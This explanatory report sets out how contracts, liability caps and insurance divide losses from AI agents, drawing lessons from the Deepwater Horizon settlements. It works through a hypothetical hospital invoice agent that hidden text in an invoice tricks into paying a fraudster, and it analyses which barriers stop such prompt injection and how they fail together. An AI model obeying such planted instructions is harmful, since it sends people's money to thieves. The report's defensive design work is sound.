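Transocean had already agreed to a $400 million criminal settlement, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cooperation Guilty Plea Agreement* (2013). A Transocean subsidiary pleaded guilty to negligently discharging oil, admitting ordinary but not gross negligence. It agreed to pay a $100 million fine, $150 million to the National Academy of Sciences for work on preventing and responding to spills, and $150 million to the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation. A court accepted the plea and imposed the sentence,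 according to the department's *Transocean Pleads Guilty, Is Sentenced to Pay $400 Million in Criminal Penalties*.

Transocean also agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Partial Consent Decree* (2013) barred it from seeking reimbursement for that penalty from BP or the other defendants. In its *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, Transocean described this restriction as also covering the criminal payments, but applying only to claims against "non-insurer defendants", which seems to leave open a claim against its insurers.

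The settlements therefore gave Transocean a reason to be careful that its contract with BP could not remove. The civil agreement also required the company to improve training and monitoring, with an independent auditor checking its work. But penalties can have these effects only where the law applies to the contractor, and the Black Elk ruling shows that it sometimes doesn't.

### What AI suppliers agree to pay

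AI suppliers also divide losses in advance, mainly by limiting how much they can owe. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* in ConductAtlas' archive of company terms. Under these terms, Anthropic provides the service "as is", and each side's liability is limited to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 ...". The terms also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits and data. Customers must decide whether the model's output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it.

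OpenAI's cap for business customers is also set at the past 12 months' payments, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. But ConductAtlas (2026) quotes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which would work rather like the one in shipping law. Anthropic's cap has no such exception and applies even to foreseeable losses, though only as far as the law allows.

OpenAI is also an orchestrator, since it runs agents called Dots that can make purchases for their users. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users "responsible for transactions made" on their behalf and require them to set appropriate limits, review what the agent does and monitor their accounts. Holding users responsible is reasonable when they give an agent poor instructions, but it is harder to defend when the agent obeys text they can't see.

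Suppliers offer customers more protection on copyright. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to defend paying business customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. Anthropic's promise also covers the data it used for training, and its liability cap doesn't apply. This puts the loss on the company best able to prevent it, because only the model provider chooses the training data.

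Both companies exclude from this promise claims that arise from combining their output with other companies' technology, and most products in a supply chain are such combinations. OpenAI also excludes customers who ignored its safety features, which at least gives customers a reason to use those features.

In return, customers agree to follow Anthropic's usage policy, and must defend Anthropic if somebody sues it over a use that breaks the policy. They must also defend it against claims related to their "inputs", the material that they or their users send to the model. An invoice is an input, so if a thief stole a payment from a hospital using hidden text in an invoice, and the hospital sued Anthropic, the firm that built the agent might have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages, with no cap. Lawyers could argue about whether the clause reaches that far, but a small firm would not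 want to be the first to litigate it.

In both industries, the customer may have to indemnify the supplier. But BP was much larger than Transocean, while a small builder could have to indemnify one of the world's leading AI companies.

Liability caps are common among AI suppliers. State of AI, a website that collects such figures, reports that the contract-rating firm TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre found in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property. Builders use caps too. Linear, which makes project-planning software, used to limit only its own liability. Its *Terms of Service Changes* (2026), in force for existing customers since July, extend the same limits to its customers' liability. This is fairer, but it helps only customers who owe Linear money, not those who have lost a lot because of Linear.

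### What insurers covered and excluded in 2026

Insurance could pay for losses that suppliers leave with their customers. Until recently, many policies did not mention AI, so a cyber policy might cover a data breach that involved an AI system. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, sometimes to cover it but more often to exclude it.

The main change is to general liability insurance, which businesses buy in case they injure people or damage property. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel (Carrier Management, 2026). The definition of generative AI, quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*,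 covers any trained model that can create "content or responses", which would include the model in almost any current agent.

The lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that, by July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Her firm, Lathrop GPM, warns in *The AI Coverage Gap* that some insurers go further, with "absolute" exclusions that remove all cover if AI is involved.

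Other policies may still pay. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) points to cyber insurance, and to "errors and omissions" insurance, which covers a technology company when its product or service fails a customer. Policies for directors may cover claims that a company exaggerated what its AI could do. (Jones Day and Lathrop GPM both advise businesses on these disputes, so they have some interest in drawing attention to them.)

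For the invoice agent, the new general liability exclusion probably matters little, because a stolen payment is neither an injury nor, normally, damage to property. The hospital would claim on its cyber or crime insurance. It should ask whether the policy covers an agent that a fraudster has deceived, since insurers designed much of this cover for deceived employees. The builder would claim on its errors and omissions policy. One weakness could produce claims from 20 hospitals in a night, so the builder needs to check the policy's total limit as well as its limit for each claim.

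Insurers can encourage care by charging less to customers with good barriers, or by requiring a payment limit. But they need to know which barriers work, which is harder with an agent than with a rig. An insurer can inspect a rig and study decades of accidents, while an agent may be running on a different model by the time the policy is due for renewal.

### Who would pay for the stolen invoices

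In the overnight fraud described earlier, 20 hospitals lose just over £1 million by 8 a.m. Suppose each hospital pays the builder £12,000 a year, and the builder pays £40,000 to the orchestrator and £60,000 to the model provider. Every contract caps liability at a year's fees. If the courts enforce the caps and every claim succeeds, the loss ends up like this:

| Party | Barrier it controls | Loss it bears |
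|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training the model to ignore hidden text | £60,000 |
| Orchestrator | Holding payments to a new account that several hospitals are paying | £40,000 |
| Builder | Payment limits and the overnight alarm | £140,000 |
| The 20 hospitals | Bank limits and approval of payments | £768,000 |

The builder owes the hospitals £240,000 and recovers £100,000 of it from its two suppliers if its claims against them succeed. It might recover nothing, because it would have to show that the suppliers owed it a duty and breached that duty. They could reply that they had provided the service "as is" and never promised to stop hidden text.

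So the party that controls a barrier often doesn't bear the loss when the barrier fails. The orchestrator could have limited the theft to £8,400 by holding the payments, but it bears at most 4% of the loss. If the hold cost £100,000 to build, the orchestrator would have little reason to spend that much to avoid a £40,000 bill. It might still build the hold to protect its reputation, though Replit and Railway acted only after a loss.

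A pure knock-for-knock contract would make the mismatch worse. Each party would bear the loss of its own property, and only the hospitals' money is at risk, so the hospitals would bear the whole £1 million. Offshore, the drilling contractor still has a strong reason to take care under this arrangement because a blowout threatens its own rig and crew, but the model provider and orchestrator have nothing comparable at stake here.

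Making the orchestrator pay for everything would be a poor solution too. No sensible company would accept unlimited risk for £40,000 a year, and the hospitals would have less reason to set limits at their own banks. A fixed sum tied to one barrier would be more practical, much like the clause that made Transocean redrill a ruined hole at a reduced rate. For example, the orchestrator could agree to pay the first £200,000 of any theft that gets past its hold on new accounts. It could probably insure against that loss, and would have good reason to check every night that the hold was working. But the builder would first have to get the orchestrator to promise the hold in writing.

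## An interface agreement for an AI service, worked through

The hospitals' invoice agent needs written promises from four parties, including the hospitals. An agreement drawn up by the offshore method would list each hazard and name an owner for each barrier against it. The draft below is an illustration that no company has signed, and its numbers are invented.

### Six hazards and their owners

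| Hazard | Barrier | Owner | Evidence that it works | Change notice | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice contains text that a person cannot see | A filter removes any text that does not show on the printed page | Builder | 300 hostile test invoices a week, with a count of those that got past the filter | Builder tells hospitals before accepting a new type of file | Builder's on-call engineer |
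| The model obeys an instruction in an invoice | Training against such attacks | Model provider | Results of a standard attack test for each version | Provider gives 60 days' notice of a retirement and same-day warning of a serious weakness | Model provider, or the builder by refusing the version |
| The agent tries to pay an unfamiliar account | Software holds the payment until the hospital confirms the account | Orchestrator | A dummy payment every night, which the hold must catch | Orchestrator tells the builder 14 days before altering the hold | Orchestrator's night staff |
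| A clerk confirms a fraudster's account | The clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file | Hospital | Two planted requests a month | Hospital tells the builder before changing who approves accounts | Anyone in the finance office |
| One fraud reaches many hospitals | An alarm blocks a new account once two hospitals have paid it | Builder, on computers outside the orchestrator's platform | A monthly drill with dummy hospitals | Orchestrator tells the builder before changing its payment records | Builder's engineer, or the orchestrator's night staff |
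| An untested model replaces the tested one | The platform runs only versions on an agreed list | Orchestrator | A record of which version read each invoice | Orchestrator asks the builder before adding a version | Builder, or a hospital by cutting off bank access |

The first four rows follow one attack from the invoice to the bank. Each company would sign only with its neighbour in the chain, as Schnurr proposes.

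No row has two owners, in line with CoSAI's principle of one accountable party. Choosing the owner is harder, but the four conditions for controlling a process in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) are a useful test. The controller needs a goal, the power to act, a way to observe the process and a sound understanding of it. For the hold on payments, the contract gives the orchestrator a goal. The orchestrator can block a payment and see the account number, but it doesn't know the hospital's suppliers. The hospital therefore has to send it an up-to-date list of suppliers, and if the list doesn't arrive, the hold should treat every account as unfamiliar.

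The companies also have to define their terms. Reid and colleagues describe two firms whose agents exchange an order for coffee dated 03-07-2026 with a quantity of 18. One firm means 18 bags on 7 March, and the other reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. In the invoice agreement, "unfamiliar account" could also be read in two ways. If it means unfamiliar to the platform, a fraudster's account that has already received money from one hospital will count as familiar when it appears on an invoice to another. The term should mean an account that the hospital receiving the invoice has never used to pay that supplier.

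The planted requests test the clerk. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known errors in among the approvals and comparing what reviewers catch under a normal workload with what they catch when they have plenty of time. A clerk might catch nine false accounts out of ten on a quiet morning and six out of ten at the end of the month. The agreement should use the lower figure, and might also cap the number of requests a clerk handles in a day.

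Finally, the agreement has to cover what happens when a party doesn't keep to it. Schnurr recommends that companies settle this in advance for suppliers that can't or won't provide the information they owe. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a template from a British society for technology lawyers, has separate clauses on third-party suppliers and on events that suspend the contract. For the invoice agent, it would be enough to stop payments to unfamiliar accounts, and continue the rest, whenever any owner's evidence is more than seven days late. Nobody would have to prove fault first, and customers would soon complain to the late supplier.

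### What a missing barrier costs

Suppose the agent reads 10,000 invoices a month across all its hospitals, and 10 of them are hostile. Three barriers stand between a hostile invoice and a theft: the filter, the model's training, and the hold with its phone call. The hold and the call count as one barrier because the money leaves if either fails. (If each fails one time in 20, the pair fails about one time in ten.)

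| Situation | Calculation | Thefts a month | Average time between thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent barriers, each failing one time in ten | 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 | About 8 years |
| One barrier is absent | 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 months |
| Two barriers always fail together | 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 months |

A barrier can be missing because two companies each assume the other provides it. If the builder and the orchestrator each rely on the other to strip out hidden text, for example, thefts become ten times as frequent, even though each company's part works as designed.

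In the last row, the builder gains nothing from the barrier it added. This could happen if it replaced the filter with a second AI check that runs on the same model as the agent. If any text that manipulates the agent also gets past the check, the two work as a single barrier.

The companies would be slow to discover either mistake from experience. At 0.1 thefts a month, there is a 55% chance of no thefts in six months, and the companies could easily take that as proof that all three barriers are in place. If they named an owner for each barrier and asked for evidence, they would find the gap in the first week.

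Chemical companies routinely do this kind of calculation, which they call layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. According to AIChE's *Overview of conditional modifiers*, it combines estimates of how often something starts to go wrong, how likely each independent layer is to fail, and how severe the result would be. According to *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015), a layer that depends on another layer, or on the event that started the problem, should get no credit. The article describes this rule as too pessimistic for partly dependent layers, but treating them as fully independent can be too optimistic. For a small builder with no data on how its barriers fail, the pessimistic rule seems better.

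### Why the true figure is probably worse

The 0.01 depends on assumptions that an AI service may not meet. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines whether different safeguards on agents' actions fail independently. On one set of test cases, a layer of fixed rules missed 52.9%, far more than one in ten. Three AI judges were each right about 84% or 85% of the time. Buying the judges from different vendors doesn't make them independent, because when two vendors' models both err on a case, they give the same wrong answer more often than not.

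Some attacks are also harder than others for every barrier to stop. *Evaluate the Stack* cites a result by Eckhardt and Lee showing that this variation in difficulty alone can make separately developed software fail together. Suppose half the hostile invoices are crude and get past each barrier 2% of the time, while the other half are clever and get past 18% of the time. Each barrier still fails one time in ten on average, but the expected number of thefts is 5 × 0.02³ + 5 × 0.18³, or about 0.03 a month, three times the original figure.

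A fraudster might also skip the hidden text and print a false account number openly. The filter and the model would both work exactly as their makers promised, but there would be no hidden text to remove and no planted instruction to reject, so only the hold and the phone call could stop the theft. If just one of the ten hostile invoices is of this kind, it adds 0.1 thefts a month, more than all the others combined.

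Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents can happen in complex systems even when no component has failed. They also warn that multiplying small probabilities gives a false sense of control, especially when the numbers come from the component's manufacturer. An HSE presentation (2016) similarly describes LOPA as poorly suited to complex systems and hard to apply to tasks that people carry out.

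These are good reasons not to write "one theft every eight years" into a contract. But comparing the rows of the table requires much less precision. Losing an independent barrier that stops most attacks makes thefts several times more frequent, whether the barrier's true failure rate is one in ten or one in five. The calculations are useful for finding missing or duplicated barriers and for deciding which promise to ask for first.

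### Ten thousand customers

The companies on the Deepwater Horizon could have sent their representatives to one meeting, but a leading model provider couldn't do that with its customers, most of whom accept its standard terms online. If it had 10,000 business customers, negotiating with each for 20 hours would take more than 100 people working full time for a year.

Standard templates cover much of this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) lists 243 control objectives in 18 areas, with information on who owns them. Suppliers can post their answers to the alliance's standard questionnaire in a registry. Public buyers, including many hospitals, can use the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which the Commission calls a working document that does not represent its official position.

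Templates tend to be vague where the details matter most. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells complains that "nothing has really changed" in the content of the Commission's revised clauses, including the important one on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Sanchez-Graells also finds the accompanying advice on fitting the clauses into a larger contract unhelpful. A hospital could agree to the accuracy clause and still not know how many fraudulent invoices the agent may pay before the supplier is in breach. A template for the invoice agent would need blanks for the test, the number of attempts and the highest acceptable number of failures.

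The orchestrator can reduce the number of agreements because it already deals with both sides. If 10,000 builders each want an agreement with three model providers, they need 30,000 agreements. If they work through 20 orchestrators instead, the orchestrators need 60 agreements with the model providers, and each builder needs one with its orchestrator. The 60 are few enough to negotiate properly, and the other 10,000 can use a template. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) describe a similar role for the orchestrator, which is to integrate and govern models for businesses.

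The arrangement also makes builders more dependent on the orchestrator. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that once a supplier has adapted its product to one orchestrator's platform, the orchestrator can take more of the profit or replace the supplier's product with its own. A builder should therefore keep its own copies of its test invoices and logs so that it can switch orchestrators. It should also avoid putting every barrier on the platform, where a single fault could disable them all, so the draft keeps the alarm on separate computers.

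### Open models and parts that change

Some providers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it. These providers may not know who their users are. They can't notify them all, suspend them or recall the copies, so nobody can sign the provider's row in the agreement.

The company that runs the model can take over most of that row. CoSAI treats "model serving" as a separate role from training, and makes the company that does it responsible for checking, when the model loads, that nobody has tampered with it. That company can also run the attack test and publish the results. The builder benefits too, because only the company running a downloaded model decides when to change or retire it.

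However, a small company may lack the skill to retrain a model that fails the test. It should then count only the other two barriers and not the model's resistance, which raises the expected thefts back to 0.1 a month. It could compensate by lowering the payment limit, or use the open model only to read invoices and leave payments to ordinary software.

Parts that change while the agent is working are harder to cover, because nobody can sign an agreement in advance with a service the agent finds mid-task. Machine-readable terms could help. Each service would publish a short file giving its version, owner, emergency contact and last test date, and the orchestrator's software would check the file before connecting. A service with no file might still supply information, but that information could not set an account number or trigger a payment. To enforce this, the software has to record where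 each piece of data came from. Reid and colleagues recommend tagging data in this way and restricting agents to approved channels.

A fraudster can also write a reassuring file, so the terms show only that somebody has made a promise. The invoice agent needs only a handful of tools, so it is simpler for the builder to list them in the agreement and block everything else. That would not work for a research assistant that has to search the whole internet, but such an assistant doesn't usually need access to a bank account.

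### Hazards nobody has listed yet

Drilling companies know what a kick is and which readings indicate one, but much less is known about how agents fail. Reid and colleagues describe the difficulty this creates for risk assessors, who have to approve a system without being able to list everything it might do. An agreement that covers six known hazards could give the parties false confidence about a seventh they haven't identified.

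The best protection is a barrier that works whatever the cause. A limit of £20,000 a night for each hospital caps the loss from hidden text, a faulty model or something nobody has thought of. Kroll and colleagues prefer to design hazards out where possible. The builder could do this by giving the agent no tool for editing suppliers' bank details, so that no instruction could make it change them.

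The agreement can also start cautiously. Reid and colleagues discuss treating an agent a little like an apprentice, who earns trust as evidence builds up, though they note that nobody can hold an agent accountable the way they could an employee. The hospitals might limit payments to £500 for the first three months and raise the limit only if the tests go well. After any incident, the companies would check whether an existing row covered it and add one if not.

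### Getting a larger company to agree

The firm that sells the invoice agent can't make a leading AI company sign anything, but it can keep its requests modest. Schnurr suggests that the more an input affects a system's risk, the more information the customer can reasonably request. The firm has a strong case for asking how often each model version follows hidden instructions, but almost no case for asking to see the provider's source code. If a result is too sensitive to share, a trusted third party could check it and report only whether the model passed.

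Economic research suggests that goodwill and modest requests won't be enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one model provider that serves several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm separately over its fee. A safer model saves the firms money, but the provider collects only part of that saving. Suppose better training would cost the provider £3 million and save 10,000 builders £500 each, or £5 million in all. If higher fees bring in only 40% of the saving, the provider gets £2 million back, so it doesn't do the training. The builders would have been willing to split the £3 million cost, but none of them would pay it alone.

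In this model, a provider with more bargaining power may invest more in safety because it recovers more of the value. Helping builders negotiate lower fees could therefore make the provider's AI model less safe, even if lower fees are fairer to builders.

Tsoy also finds that builders do less safety work when the provider does more, because each builder aims for a certain total and adds only what the provider has left undone. If the target is 100 units and the provider raises its share from 60 to 80, the builder cuts its own from 40 to 20. That is harmless if one company's safety work can replace another's, but a filter and a well-trained model are separate barriers, and each catches some of what the other misses. Giving each its own row in the agreement makes it harder for the builder to use a better model as a reason to drop its filter.

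A rule that covers only builders could make matters worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows why with a model of one provider and one builder. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each unit of safety in the finished product earns £2 million, which the two companies split equally. Each company's cost, in millions of pounds, is the square of the number of units it adds.

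| Minimum set by the rule | Provider adds | Builder adds | Total safety | Provider's profit (£m) | Builder's profit (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Finished product: 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Model: 0.6, finished product: 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With no rule, each company adds safety until another unit would cost more than it earns. If the law makes the builder responsible for reaching a total safety level of 0.8, the provider can do nothing, knowing the builder will make up the difference. The product ends up less safe than with no rule. If the law instead sets a minimum for each company, safety rises and both earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

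This backfiring does not occur in Tsoy's model, where minimum standards for either the provider or the firms maintain or raise total safety investment, although very strict standards could drive companies out of the market. The two papers make different assumptions about costs and competition, and neither tests its predictions on real companies. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. Both papers still support a minimum duty for the model provider, and Laufer and colleagues give a good reason not to place the whole burden on the builder.

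Publishing test results could also push builders to compete on safety, because hospitals could see how many fraudulent invoices each product paid. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study prices and quality, not safety. In their analysis, policies that strengthen competition on quality always benefit consumers but reduce the profits of firms that build on the AI model. Builders may therefore resist publishing results unless hospitals insist.

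### Which hazards are worth negotiating over

A specially written agreement is worth negotiating when the harm from a hazard would be large or hard to reverse and more than one company controls the barriers against it. Most hazards of an AI service don't justify this. Standard terms are enough when the harm is small, and a company that controls all the barriers needs good internal procedures more than a contract.

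| Hazard | Suitable agreement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a total or writes a clumsy email | Standard terms | The harm is small and somebody can correct it |
| The agent pays an invoice twice | Standard terms, with a tested setting that blocks repeats | A genuine supplier will usually return the money |
| A fraudster steals one payment | A template with the owners and test results filled in | The loss is limited, but the barriers belong to several companies |
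| The same fraud empties many hospitals' accounts overnight | Negotiated between the builder and the orchestrator | The loss is large, and it takes both to stop it quickly |
| A weakness in one model exposes thousands of products at once | Negotiated between the model provider and each large orchestrator | A builder can neither see nor repair it |
| An agent can alter patients' treatment or permanently delete their records | Negotiated by everyone in the chain, with joint tests before use | People could die, and nobody could undo the harm |

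For the invoice agent, the builder and the orchestrator have to negotiate about three things: the hold, the alarm and the list of approved models. The model provider can publish its commitments once for everyone, and the hospital can fill in a form. If the orchestrator refuses to discuss these three things, the builder can look for another orchestrator, or sell an agent that only prepares payments for a person at the hospital to send.

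The builder cannot meet the requirements in the last row of the table by itself. If a hospital wanted the same agent to order medicines and the model provider offered only its standard terms, the builder should turn the work down.
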